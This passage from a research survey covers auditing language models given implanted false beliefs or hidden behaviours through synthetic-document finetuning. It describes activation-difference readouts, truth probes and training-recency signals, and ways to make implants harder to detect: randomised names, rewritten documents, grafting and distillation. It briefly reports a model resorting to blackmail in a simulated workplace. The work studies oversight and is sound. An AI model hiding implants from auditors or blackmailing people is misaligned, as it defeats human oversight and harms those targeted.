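Details from the documents can also appear in otherwise normal answers. Slocum and colleagues give an example from the model trained on false claims about the approval of the ALS drug Relyvrio. When a user asks for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, the model writes a scene in which a Dr. Rodriguez reviews trial results showing a 37% reduction in functional decline. It repeats the figure when asked how regulators evaluate drugs for rare diseases. Rodriguez is the invented expert who appears in more than half of the documents about Relyvrio, so the scene reproduces a stylistic signature of the corpus as well as the implanted subject.

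Having a model write the user's turn can expose training text that was excluded from the loss. One AuditBench behaviour, giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, was rarely found by the investigator through chat. When the investigator had a model trained on sample conversations write user messages, the invented users said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then found the behaviour in 14 of 16 audits. The loss in that model's behaviour training covered only the assistant's messages, but the model still learned what kind of user appeared in the conversations.

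### Recall, paraphrase and confession as evidence

Verbatim recall is the best evidence that a model trained on a particular text, but an auditor needs the text to confirm it. Barbero and colleagues could search OLMo's training data for matches. An auditor without access to the training data can't tell a recalled article from one the model invented.

Paraphrase is easier to use in that situation because the auditor can compare samples. If the same institute or percentage appears in samples with unrelated openings, the model probably learned it from many documents. Where an earlier checkpoint is available, the auditor should run the same prompts on it, since language models also repeat certain names regardless of the finetuning data. Only details that became more common after finetuning are evidence of what was in that data.

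A confession is a model's claim about itself, and it may be true even if no document states it. Cywiński and colleagues trained one model to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", and another to tailor its advice to the user's gender. The training texts never stated either secret, but making the assistant begin its answer with words such as "My secret is:" was still among the most effective ways to expose them.

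Confessions can also be false. In AuditBench, the investigator could push a model's activations towards those of honest answers. Models altered this way often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

A model that correctly identifies what it was recently trained on may still not recognize that information as false. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had recently been finetuned on some information and asked them to identify it. The models named the implanted claim about as often when told the information was true as when told it was false. They seem to have named whatever was most prominent, without judging its accuracy.

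Some confessions contain recalled text, which the auditor can assess separately. When the replicated auditing-game model confessed, it cited "a groundbreaking study from the University of Oxford", published in December 2024. The same phrase and date appear in a universe context that AuditBench reprints as an example. The model's explanation of its own habits could be a plausible guess, so its citation of a nonexistent study is better evidence of synthetic training documents, especially if it cites the same study in separate conversations.

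None of this evidence establishes that the model has an objective. The replicated model could describe the biases before it consistently exploited them, so an auditor who recovers a document about reward models still has to test whether the model acts on its contents.

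## Traces of the documents in the model's activations

Concealment training can stop a model from writing anything that resembles the synthetic documents it was finetuned on. An auditor with the model's weights from before and after finetuning can still compare the two versions' activations, even if neither version's output mentions the subject of the documents.

The comparison uses activations, the vectors a language model computes for every token after each layer. Each vector typically contains a thousand or more numbers. Finetuning changes these vectors, even on text unrelated to the finetuning data.

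### Turning a difference into words

The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025). It doesn't require a guess about the implant. Both models read the same 10,000 texts from an ordinary pretraining corpus, and a program records their activations at the first five tokens, halfway up the stack of layers. Let hⱼ(x) be the original model's vector at token j of text x, and h′ⱼ(x) the finetuned model's. For each of the five positions, the program averages the difference over all N texts:

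δⱼ = (1/N) Σₓ [h′ⱼ(x) − hⱼ(x)].

Averaging isolates what the texts have in common. Suppose that the difference on each text is a shift c, the same for every text, plus a part of typical size s that varies independently from text to text. Over 10,000 texts the varying part shrinks to

s / √10,000 = s / 100,

so even a common shift only a tenth as large as s would be ten times larger than what remains of the variation. The first five tokens of a random web page seldom give a model any reason to expect cakes. If the common shift points towards cakes anyway, it must come from the finetuning.

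ADL translates the five vectors into tokens in two ways. The logit lens treats δⱼ as if it were the model's final activation. It applies the model's last rescaling step and then the matrix W that normally gives each token in the vocabulary a score:

p = softmax(W · norm(δⱼ)),

where softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The other translation, Patchscope, uses a prompt that repeats each of its words, such as "man → man 1135 → 1135 hello → hello ?". The program overwrites the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of δⱼ. Because the prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, the model tends to continue with a token for whatever the inserted vector represents. Minder and colleagues run three versions of the prompt and keep only the tokens that rank high in all of them, since the words in a prompt can otherwise leak into the result.

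Finally, the auditor can steer the finetuned model with the difference by adding αδⱼ to its activations at every token while it answers an ordinary chat prompt. α is set as large as possible without making the text incoherent. Steering exaggerates what the finetuning added. When the researchers steered a small Gemma model trained on the cake documents and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began a text headed "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method". Patchscope's top token for the same model was "Culinary", and its other top tokens included "masterful" and the Korean words for "art" and "science".

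These readings show the subject and tone of the documents, but not the oven temperature.

### What an agent can learn from the readings

At the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the finetuning data, depending on the organism. However, the model that judged relevance had a description of that data. Minder and colleagues gave the readings to an AI agent based on GPT-5 to test whether they help an auditor who doesn't know what the data is about.

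The experiments used 33 model organisms, finetuned from seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were SDF models, made by implanting each of five false claims separately in four models. Six had learned to give harmful advice, six had learned to hide a secret word, and one had learned to love cats after being trained on number sequences. The agent saw the token lists and both a steered and an unsteered answer to each of 20 prompts. It could then test its ideas by sending more prompts to the original and finetuned models. A chat-only agent received ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts, without the token lists or steered answers. A grader scored each final description from 1 to 5.

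| Agent | Further prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL readings | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With ADL readings | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

For an SDF model, grade 2 requires only the rough topic, so "business strategy" would be enough for documents about why one carmaker became more productive. Grade 4 requires about a quarter of the key facts in general terms, or a tenth of them exactly. The readings therefore usually reveal the documents' topic, but much less often their claims.

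A weaker agent, which did not reason before answering, reached grade 2 for 97% of organisms with the readings and for 12% with fifty chat prompts. These figures come from a single run, but they suggest that the readings contribute more than the agent's skill at questioning models.

The trace can be detected without the exact checkpoint from before SDF. For five SDF claims in two small models, the researchers compared the finished organism with the pretrained model from before any assistant training, so the difference included all of post-training as well as the synthetic documents. The trace was fainter, but the agent's grades did not differ significantly. The trace is also not a by-product of low-rank adapters, since retraining three models by updating all their weights made it slightly stronger.

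Other methods recover the same subject. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models' output scores for each token, without needing their internal activations, and clearly picks out words about baking in a cake organism. This agrees with Minder and colleagues' finding that the token readings become more relevant in later layers, although steering works best with the middle layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) replaces the logit lens with a Jacobian lens, which multiplies δⱼ by a matrix that estimates how a small change at one layer alters the final activation. This avoids assuming that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the network as at the end. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether a system that describes activations in ordinary language can also describe the differences between them.

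Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, look for individual features instead of an average shift. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary of features from the activations of both models, and a feature that counts for much more in the finetuned model probably comes from the finetuning. Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss such features, because a rare, small change contributes little to the reconstruction error they minimise. Kassem and colleagues therefore add a term for errors in reconstructing the difference itself:

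‖(h′ − h) − (W′ − W₀)z‖²,

where z lists how active each feature is, and W₀ and W′ convert features back into activations of the original and finetuned models. In a model trained on the Kansas referendum documents, one of the features that came out responded to "abortion", "Kansas", "margin" and "turnout".

Across ten organisms, the method roughly matched ADL without needing an agent to ask questions. But it takes far more compute, since training used about 200 million tokens, whereas ADL averages activations from 50,000 token positions. By default, the training text also included the finetuning data, which an outside auditor would not have, but leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

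### Why the difference is so easy to read

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting, much like the model's tendency to mention cakes in unrelated answers. Because all the documents share a subject, representing cakes from the first token slightly lowers the loss on each one. If the training set contains nothing else, this carries no penalty during training.

They tested the explanation by removing the shift while leaving the other effects of finetuning in place. At each token, they replaced the part of the finetuned activation that lies along δ with the original model's value:

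h̃ = P h + (I − P) h′, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖².

Here I is the identity matrix, and P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along δ. For example, suppose activations have two numbers, with δ = (2, 0), h = (1, 2) and h′ = (4, 3). Then P keeps only the first number, so h̃ = (1, 3), which takes its first number from the original activation h and its second from the finetuned activation h′.

If the shift is overfitting, removing it should make the model worse at predicting the synthetic documents and better at predicting ordinary text. The loss on the synthetic documents rose in all three models. The loss on ordinary text fell in the Qwen and Llama models but rose slightly in the Gemma model, by about as much as when the researchers replaced the activations along an arbitrary direction. They think finetuning had changed the Gemma model so much that any such replacement disrupts it.

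The explanation also predicts that unrelated text in the training set should weaken the trace, because predicting cake-related text would then increase the model's loss on every page about something else. The researchers held the number of synthetic documents at 40,000 and added web pages from C4. Adding one web page for every ten synthetic documents reduced the trace substantially. With two web pages per synthetic document, steered answers in all three models were about as similar to the synthetic documents as ordinary answers were, although a few relevant tokens remained in Qwen.

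This matters for the 91% result because the SDF models used to obtain it were trained on synthetic documents alone. SDF training usually adds an equal number of web pages, and at that ratio no agent averaged above grade 2 on the models tested. Those models had only 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, so the trace might persist better in a larger one.

Adding web pages can also weaken the belief. In the Llama model, the trace disappeared at the lowest ratio, but the belief scores fell as well. The other two models lost much less of the belief as their traces faded. A faint trace is therefore poor evidence that a model has no implant, since the implant's documents may simply have been mixed with other text during training. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, likewise find that readability varies strongly with how a model organism was trained, even when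 the behaviour is equally strong.

Suppressing the shift directly was less effective. The researchers finetuned three models while removing the five δ directions from the middle layer on every pass, so that the models could not use them there. A substantial trace still formed, and the agent's results changed as intended in only one of the three models.

ADL detects little after broad training. Minder and colleagues compared three pretrained models with their released chat versions, which had been trained to answer questions on all kinds of subjects. The readings were generally no more relevant to chat data than the baselines. The one exception was a position in Qwen where seven Chinese phrases, such as "under the circumstance", counted as relevant, but the researchers could not tell whether these meant anything. Because they did not have the real post-training data and used a public dataset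 instead, they could have missed a trace specific to the developers' data.

Three image-reading models specialised in biomedicine, food or satellite pictures had training of intermediate breadth and gave intermediate results. Their tokens showed almost no trace of the training, and steering revealed a slight one. An agent that used only these readings still did better than a chat-only agent with fifty prompts. It lost this advantage when it could also question the models, because it was limited to text and wasted its prompts describing imaginary pictures.

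### Whether the implant looks like knowledge

ADL finds the subject of the documents whether or not the model believes what they claim. To study belief, researchers use truth probes, which test whether a model's activations differ between statements it treats as true and statements it treats as false. A linear probe takes the activation a at the end of a statement and computes

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · a + b)),

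where training sets the weights w and the constant b. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far each statement lies along it.

Slocum and colleagues trained a truth probe on facts unrelated to the implants. Each example described a real thing, such as a Colombian airline, and gave it a correct or incorrect category, such as "company" or "plant". They then applied the probe to statements about each implanted claim. They counted an implant as successful when the probe classified the implanted answer as true and the real one as false. The success rate was high for most SDF claims, but not for the most egregious.

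The result is weaker evidence of belief than it seems, because an unmodified model whose system prompt told it to accept the claim also scored highly, although its "belief" often collapsed under challenge. However, when the researchers told both models that they had been finetuned on something false, the probe's score fell more for the prompted model than for the SDF model.

An auditor also can't use an ordinary probe to identify which of a model's beliefs were implanted, because a successful implant falls on the "true" side with everything else the model accepts. An adversarial probe tests whether any direction separates false implants from the model's other beliefs. For this test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true facts and 20 false ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe to tell true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it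 on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. The probe could catch a false implant only if it found a direction that marked the other false implants as false, kept real knowledge and true implants on the true side, and still worked on a subject left out of its training.

Most of the false implanted claims were detected. The undetected ones were the most plausible: all of those about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, and three of the five about recent events before it. Claims about events after the cutoff, such as one that a tariff plan announced in April 2025 never took effect, contradict nothing in the model's earlier training. Claims about recent events before the cutoff, such as one that a golfer turned down a rival league's offer in 2022, contradict some news reports but not basic knowledge of the world. A claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law conflicts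 with far more of what the model has learned.

If a claim escapes this test, that shows only that no single direction at the layer examined identified it as implanted. A more complex classifier might detect it, and so might a linear one in a larger model. However, the prober can learn from dozens of labelled implants in the same model, which a real auditor would not have.

### Why a detectable implant may still be believed

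A simplified model shows what the true implants add to this experiment. Suppose that the activation for a statement is

a = t u + s v,

where u and v are separate directions. The number t is 1 if the model treats the statement as true and −1 if it treats it as false, and s is 1 if the model learned the statement from synthetic documents and 0 otherwise.

| Statement | t | s |
|---|---|---|
| Fact learned in ordinary training | 1 | 0 |
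| True fact implanted with synthetic documents | 1 | 1 |
| False claim implanted and believed | 1 | 1 |
| False claim implanted but disbelieved | −1 | 1 |

Without the second row, which holds the true implants, a probe along v separates every false implant from ordinary knowledge, even those the model believes, because it detects where the claims came from. When the true implants are included, v no longer separates false claims from true ones, because a believed false claim and an implanted true one have the same activation. Only the disbelieved claims can still be separated. This would explain why leaving out the true implants made the false ones easier to detect, though two of the five claims about events before the cutoff still went largely undetected.

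Real activations contain more than these two components, and the control can't balance all of them. For example, the model that writes the documents may present a false claim as a startling discovery and a true one matter-of-factly. A probe could then use tone to separate false implanted claims from true ones, even if the trained model believed both.

Slocum and colleagues broke an adversarial probe down into the features of a sparse autoencoder. Some were features one would expect in a truth probe, such as one for false statements about geography and history, which had a score of −0.36. Another responds to hypothetical scenarios, such as a snail crawling around the moon. But a feature for "normalness", which responds to text about what is typical or statistically expected, had a score of 0.34, almost as large in magnitude. A related feature responds to cautious and traditional choices. The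 researchers suspect that the probe uses these features because the synthetic documents so often describe their claims as surprising. If so, part of what looks like a trace of falsehood is a stylistic signature of the documents.

A probe's direction might separate the claims perfectly even if the model never uses that information to answer questions, because researchers choose the labels and fit the probe. A more direct test of disbelief would change the activations along that direction and check whether the model's answers about the claim also change. The gravity model's inconsistent answers are also evidence, and they show without any probe that its belief is shallow.

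*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers check whether SDF has worked with essentially the same techniques they would use to look for any belief in a model. So although they know what the documents said, behavioural tests only let them infer what the model believes.

### A record of when the model learned something

The component s in the simplified model could also reflect timing. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) found in *Fresh in memory* that activations encode how recently a model was trained on a piece of information. They took questions and answers about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a meaningless alias so that the model could not use what it already knew. They then split the people into six groups and finetuned Llama 3.2 1B on one group after another.

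Afterwards they asked the model new questions about the aliases and averaged its activations for each group. When projected onto a suitable plane, the six averages lay almost on a straight line, in the order in which the model had been trained on the groups. A linear probe could tell people in the first group from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, even though it had not been trained on those people. Differences in activation size, loss or the model's confidence did not fully explain the result.

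To test whether a group's position on the line reflects the model's first or latest exposure to it, the researchers retrained the model on one of the earlier groups. That group moved to the "most recent" end. More training on a group also pushed it in this direction. But recency cannot fully explain the order. After 30 more passes over all six groups mixed together, which made exposure to every group equally recent, the averages kept their original order and the probe was still right about 63% of the time.

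Two variations bring the experiment closer to SDF. The signal was just as strong when the model was trained on each text only once but on five times as many different texts about each person. It also appeared with a low-rank adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model, where the probe reached about 85%. An SDF corpus might well leave a similar signal, since it contains thousands of different documents, each used once to train an adapter at the end of training.

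It is less clear whether an auditor could use the probe. The aliases were new to the model, whereas a model with the cake implant has read about baking throughout pretraining, so its activations on the subject would reflect both early and late exposure. The probe also needs examples whose order in training is known. An auditor could perhaps create these by finetuning a copy of the model on invented facts in a known order, and then measure where a suspicious claim falls on the line. This might work because the line pointed in roughly the same direction in four separate runs with different data, which suggests that the direction already existed in the pretrained model. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared stages of finetuning and left the order of pretraining data to future work.

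A model may also be able to use this information itself. After additional finetuning, the model could name the training stage of an alias it had not been asked about before with about 80% accuracy. Because it needed that finetuning, the result does not show that models normally use this information.

### Could the model notice that the documents are synthetic?

When researchers published the SDF method in 2025, the AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the implanted beliefs would be brittle. Kulveit argued that they might change only a model's surface responses, and that the part of the model that predicts text probably already tracks whether documents sound synthetic. Kulveit compared such a model to Soviet party members who learned the propaganda in *Pravda* and repeated it in the appropriate settings, perhaps without believing it. A model that reflected on its synthetic "facts"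 might recognise many of them as lies.

Sam Marks, one of the researchers who developed the method, replied that the comparison does not fit the training. Party members practise saying approved things, whereas an SDF model is trained on what look like web pages, outside any conversation, and the assistant then expresses the belief without having been trained to state it. Marks also reported that when the researchers told a model about the technique and asked what was actually true, it still gave the implanted answers. Marks accepted that such tests could mislead and that the question was empirical. Kulveit agreed that it was empirical, but noted that models finetuned to make false statements about themselves, such as having no goals, can sometimes be led to doubt those statements.

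Later experiments support part of each position. Llama 3.3 70B can recognise many of the documents as synthetic, and the probe trained without true implants shows that their origin leaves a trace in the activations, so Kulveit's premise seems right. But this trace does not usually lead the model to reject the claim. Slocum and colleagues gave SDF models a system prompt saying that they had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. Their belief fell only slightly, but it fell substantially in models that had only been prompted to accept the claim. Kulveit's prediction that implanted beliefs would be brittle holds best for egregious claims, such as the one about gravity.

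Slocum and colleagues found that SDF became more effective as models got larger and still worked on models that knew about the technique. But they warn that a sufficiently intelligent model could notice the marks of synthetic training and infer that the claims it learned that way may be false.

In the discussion with Kulveit and Marks, another researcher proposed teaching a model 100 false facts, finetuning it to tell true from false using 50 of them, and seeing whether it can then identify the other 50. This stricter test resembles the adversarial probe, except that training can change the whole model instead of fitting one direction to its activations. The researcher expected the SDF models of the time to fail by learning to pick out the remaining false facts. Like the probe, though, the test would need true facts implanted in the same way. Otherwise, the model could pick out the false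 facts by learning to recognise what it had read in synthetic documents.

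## What changes when the documents are varied or placed earlier

To keep auditors from recognising an implant by its documents, a builder can change the documents' text or when they enter training. Better text removes stylistic signatures, such as recurring names, while earlier placement removes provenance signatures, mainly the late block of training on these documents. Researchers have tried several versions of both changes but have seldom checked whether they make the implant harder to audit.

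### Repairing the text

Apollo Research, whose documents mentioned Sarah Chen 439,000 times, added a section to its generation prompt listing names, phrases and other patterns to avoid. Models tend to replace banned names with new favourites. Randomly generated names, which the team also put into the prompts, avoid this by taking the choice away from the model. If a program draws each name from M equally likely ones, two documents share a name with probability

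M × (1/M)² = 1/M.

If each expert's name is drawn at random from 1,000 first names and 1,000 surnames, two experts have a one in a million chance of sharing a full name, compared with at least one in four when a model gives half its experts the same name. This change should not weaken the implanted belief, because Slocum and colleagues found that replacing or removing the invented experts did not weaken it.

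Random names can't replace a name that the implant depends on. In AuditBench, the name PRISM-4 links the documents to the system prompt that brings out the behaviour. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) reports that, without that system prompt, 15.2% of 18,584 completions from the Qwen versions of AuditBench's document-trained models mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer, Nexus. In a sample of 300 such completions, 41% answered prompts that had nothing to do with AI. When asked what had inspired the author of an unnamed book, one model credited PRISM-4's habit of praising people. One of AuditBench's builders replied that the benchmark's main results came from the Llama versions, so the rate there may differ.

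Tang and colleagues tried harder than most to make their documents about well-loved animals, such as bears, look like ordinary pretraining text. For each document, they gave the generating model three real excerpts from one of five parts of the Pile, the Pythia models' pretraining corpus. The five parts were general web pages, Wikipedia, medical abstracts and two discussion sites, StackExchange and Hacker News. The model imitated the excerpts' tone and structure but chose its own topic, and it had to mention the popularity of bears in passing, as common knowledge. One resulting article describes an autumn festival whose posters have featured bears for decades.

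The prompt also ruled out invented survey figures, and a program rejected documents that mentioned the animal only in the first or last sentence. Other filters kept at most three documents with the same opening words and removed near-duplicates (those whose sets of five-word sequences had a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.5). About 8,000 of the 10,000 documents for each animal remained.

The duplicate filter is fairly lenient. The two passages about Sarah Chen's cakes compared earlier have seven and nine five-word runs and share three of them, so their similarity is

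3 / (7 + 9 − 3) = 0.23,

and both would pass. The passing mentions probably matter more, because they remove the shared subject, the open statement of the claim and the tone of surprise. They might also weaken the trace in the activations, since a model gains less from expecting bears at the start of an article about a festival. But a single model still wrote all the documents, and none of the filters checks for recurring names.

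Tang and colleagues built this corpus to study how preferences pass between models, and did not test whether an auditor could find the preference. They also trained 160-million-parameter models for five passes over the documents. SDF usually makes only one pass, so the recipe might implant a belief less well there.

Their other experiments suggest that changing the text can affect how training changes the model, as well as how conspicuous the text is. Moving the statements about bears from the end of each document to the start left the trained model's preference about as strong, but a second model trained to match its token probabilities acquired much less of it. Writing the statements in the first person strengthened the first model's preference but also reduced how much of it the second model acquired. Two corpora can therefore produce similar scores on direct questions but change the model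 in different ways.

A builder can also rewrite existing documents instead of inventing new ones. Datology AI, a company that prepares training data, describes both approaches for pretraining. Having a large model write from its own knowledge is expensive and reproduces that model's quirks, while having small models rephrase web pages costs less and gives better coverage and diversity. To implant the cake belief, a builder could rephrase real baking pages and change the oven temperature in each. The names and plots would come from many human authors, but the phrasing would still be the rewriting model's. The method could also leave a new provenance signature, because an auditor who matched the rewritten pages to their originals would find the same change in all of them.

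Szablewski and colleagues used in-place rewriting for one of their behaviours, but on pairs of sample answers rather than documents. For another behaviour, they compared models trained on examples from existing datasets with models trained on fully synthetic examples. Both sets showed the behaviour equally often, but it was generally harder to read from the activations of the models trained on synthetic examples. One would expect the opposite if synthetic style were the main giveaway. The researchers have not identified which features of the data caused the difference.

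| Change to the text | Signature it targets | What it leaves | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden names and phrases | The listed items | The model's next favourites | Apollo uses it but reports no audit |
| Random names | Recurring experts | Stock phrases, and names the implant needs | Apollo reports success; changing names does not weaken belief |
| Removing near-duplicates | Repeated openings and passages | Paraphrases and recurring names | Tang and colleagues used it but ran no audit |
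| Imitating real sub-corpora | Shared subject, open claims, tone of surprise | The generating model's habits | It implanted a preference in small models; no audit |
| Rewriting existing documents | Invented plots and experts | The rewriter's phrasing and a link to the originals | Audited with preference pairs, not with documents |

### Grafting the update onto a finished model

Changing the text of the documents doesn't change when they enter training. To place them realistically, a builder would have to train a pretrained model on them, then run all of post-training, and repeat both steps after every change to the corpus. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) propose an approximation called grafting, which takes less compute.

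Let θ_pre be the weights after pretraining, θ_post the weights of the finished assistant, and L(θ; D) the next-token loss on the synthetic documents D. The usual method looks for a change to the assistant's weights that lowers this loss:

Δ_usual = argmin over Δ of L(θ_post + Δ; D).

Grafting looks for a change to the pretrained weights instead,

Δ_graft = argmin over Δ of L(θ_pre + Δ; D),

and then adds it to the assistant:

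θ_graft = θ_post + Δ_graft = θ_pre + Δ_graft + (θ_post − θ_pre).

The last expression is the pretrained model, plus what it learned from the documents, plus the change post-training had already made. Grafting assumes that post-training would have made the same change if the documents had come first. Suppose one weight is 2 after pretraining and 5 after post-training, and training on the documents raises it by 1. Grafting sets it to 6. In real mid-training, post-training would start from 3 and might not add exactly 3.

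### Reality drift

Synthetic documents often describe invented companies, people and AI systems, which the trained model is meant to treat as real. Nutter and colleagues found that the usual method also makes models more likely to treat unrelated invented things as real, an effect they call reality drift.

They measured it with questions such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is", where tavoxidine is a drug name made up for the test. For each entity e, they compared the probabilities of the two possible endings, adjusted for length:

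b(e) = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional)),

and averaged the result over seven phrasings and several system prompts. The separation is the average b(e) for real entities, such as penicillin, minus the average for invented ones. Reality drift is the separation before SDF minus the separation after it.

The table shows results for Qwen3-14B, averaged over four AuditBench behaviours and measured before concealment training. The behaviour score is a language model's rating, out of 100, of how clearly the answers show the implanted behaviour. The Tyrell Corporation is a company in the film *Blade Runner*.

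| | Before SDF | Usual method | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyrell Corporation judged real | 3% | 53% | 18% |
| Harry Potter judged real | 1% | 55% | 25% |
| Separation between real and made-up entities | 87.4 points | 31.4 points | 69.7 points |
| Reality drift | – | 56.0 points | 17.7 points |
| Entities in the documents judged real | 25.1% | 95.1% | 98.1% |
| Behaviour score | 24.5 | 60.9 | 53.6 |

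Reality drift could help an auditor who doesn't know what the implant is about. The auditor could ask the model about a list of fictional companies and compare its answers with those of an earlier checkpoint. If the model were unusually likely to treat the companies as real, that would suggest that late training had disturbed it, but wouldn't show what that training contained. Nutter and colleagues used reality drift to assess damage, so it is unknown how well it would distinguish SDF from other kinds of finetuning.

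Real and made-up entities also became harder to tell apart with a linear probe on the activations, mainly because the scores for real entities fell. Their average dropped from 76% to 60% after the usual method and to 67% after grafting, while scores for made-up entities rose by only a few points. In the question test, the change came mainly from higher scores for made-up entities.

Grafting might reduce drift partly because it implants the behaviour less strongly, but this does not seem to be the whole explanation. In Llama 3.3 70B, the behaviour score was 27.2 before SDF, 74.6 after the usual method and 42.5 after grafting. After concealment training, the Llama models' behaviour scores differed by only about two points on average, yet across both model families the grafted models still rated made-up entities as real 10 to 35 percentage points less often.

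The other result comes from models with false beliefs instead of hidden behaviours. Nutter and colleagues compared the grafted model with an early checkpoint from the usual method. Belief in the false claims was about equally strong in both, at 82% in the grafted model and 84% at the checkpoint. Grafting had reduced the separation by 6.8 points, while the usual method had reduced it by 27.0 points at that checkpoint.

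The effect seems to depend on whether the update is trained before or after the model learns to follow instructions. Nutter and colleagues trained updates at several stages of OLMo 3 32B and added each one to the final instruction-following model, whose separation was originally 72.1 points. The update trained before any post-training left it at 69.5, while updates trained at any later stage reduced it to between 41.8 and 48.7. The grafted model showed the behaviour less strongly, scoring 42.4 against 57.0 for the usual method.

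### Comparison with real mid-training

To test the approximation, Nutter and colleagues trained the Qwen3-14B base model on synthetic documents about an animal-welfare behaviour, mixed with an equal amount of educational web text, then post-trained it on 200,000 examples. A control model went through the same stages with more web text in place of the synthetic documents. They applied grafting and the usual method to the control model.

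Real mid-training, grafting and the usual method all made the model believe in the entities from the documents, at rates of 94–95% compared with 53% for the control. But the mid-trained model showed almost no reality drift, rating made-up entities as real only 5 percentage points more often than the control did. The grafted model rated them as real 50% of the time and the model trained the usual way did so 61% of the time, so grafting avoided only about a third of the drift. The usual method also reduced the score on a test of school mathematics from 82% to 3%, while the grafted model scored 65% and the mid-trained model 92%.

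The behaviour was weaker after real mid-training than after the usual method or grafting. The mid-trained model scored 46, compared with 66 for the usual method, 72 for grafting and 29 for the control. A grafted organism can therefore show the behaviour more strongly than a model would if the same documents had come before post-training.

A larger experiment suggests that this may be because post-training undoes much of the documents' effect. Nutter and colleagues tested whether a 120-billion-parameter model, which other researchers had mid-trained on documents about good values, would resort to blackmail in a simulated workplace. After post-training with reinforcement learning, it did so in 32.5% of trials, compared with 45% for a control. When they instead grafted the documents' effect onto the control after post-training, so that the effect never went through that stage, the rate was 0.2%.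 *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) also describes mixed evidence on whether the effects of mid-training survive later stages.

Grafting also leaves a provenance signature in place. An auditor with the original assistant can subtract its weights from those of the grafted model and recover Δ_graft exactly, then compare the two models' activations as before. Nutter and colleagues did not test whether the implant was harder to find this way. After real mid-training, no checkpoint differs from the finished model only by the documents. The auditor could compare the finished model with the pretrained one, but the difference would include all of post-training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found a readable trace in a similar comparison, but in models trained on the documents last.

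The document tag reduces reality drift even when placement stays the same. When Nutter and colleagues added it to the usual method, belief in made-up entities fell from 58.8% to 27.7%, and belief in well-known fictional ones fell from 51.7% to 25.7%. The average behaviour score fell by 12.8 points. Combining the tag with grafting reduced belief in made-up entities further, to 9.7%, and lowered the behaviour score by 9.6 points compared with grafting alone.

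### Comparing recipes at equal strength

An implant may be hard to find just because it is weak. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski and colleagues controlled for this in 61 model organisms built from OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 models with about a billion parameters each. Each has one of three harmless behaviours: asserting false facts about cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines whenever the subject is military.

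The team used seven recipes. Six train a finished assistant on synthetic documents, sample conversations or preference pairs, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated training, repeats the preference stage of OLMo's own post-training with a small part of the data changed to favour the behaviour, with no separate training on the behaviour afterwards. The team adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until models trained for the same behaviour showed it in a similar share of relevant answers. Most were within six percentage points of the integrated version, though OLMo's document-trained cake models were somewhat weaker.

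The researchers then tried to identify the behaviours with steering, the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. Integrated training gave the lowest or second-lowest oracle and steering scores for nearly every behaviour and model. Oracle accuracy averaged 10.8% for integrated organisms and 41.1% across all trained organisms. The logit lens was an exception for the Italian-food behaviour.

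The integrated organisms learned from preference pairs, so this result does not show how hard synthetic documents would be to detect if they entered training earlier. Comparing integrated training with SDF changes both the format and the placement. The comparison with late training on preference pairs is fairer because the format stays the same, but it does not involve documents. Integrated training also takes place within post-training, well after pretraining. Szablewski and colleagues expect still earlier placement to make behaviours harder to detect, but they did not test this.

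When models were matched for the strength of the behaviour, mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect on the accuracy of activation oracles. In eight comparisons on OLMo models, mixing substantially reduced accuracy in two, increased it in two and made little difference in four. Earlier experiments had found that mixing in web pages reliably weakened the activation trace, but the belief also weakened in some of those models, so part of the effect may have come from a weaker implant. This explanation is uncertain because the studies also used different models and kinds of data.

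Distillation, which trains a new model on an organism's answers, made behaviours harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues trained students from a different model family than their teachers, again matching the strength of the behaviour. The oracles averaged 16.3% accuracy across students, and 21.7% across those whose teachers had learned from synthetic documents. This may be because a student never sees the documents and so does not pick up their unnatural style. If so, a builder could remove the stylistic signature by using the document-trained model only as a teacher. However, the student still learns from a late block of conversations, so the provenance signature of late training remains.

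### Checking more than the behaviour

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that builders should check that a model organism has learned the intended behaviour, keeps its general abilities and produces natural outputs, including reasoning and activations. They measure the naturalness of activations by the share of Patchscope tokens related to the implant. A lower share means that the activations reveal less about the training.

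They applied these checks to 19 of the OLMo organisms from the *Lottery* study.

| Recipe | Relevant tokens, cake facts | Relevant tokens, Italian food |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | 22.5% | 4.6% |
| Documents with web pages | 25.2% | 0.3% |
| Conversations only | 0% | 0.2% |
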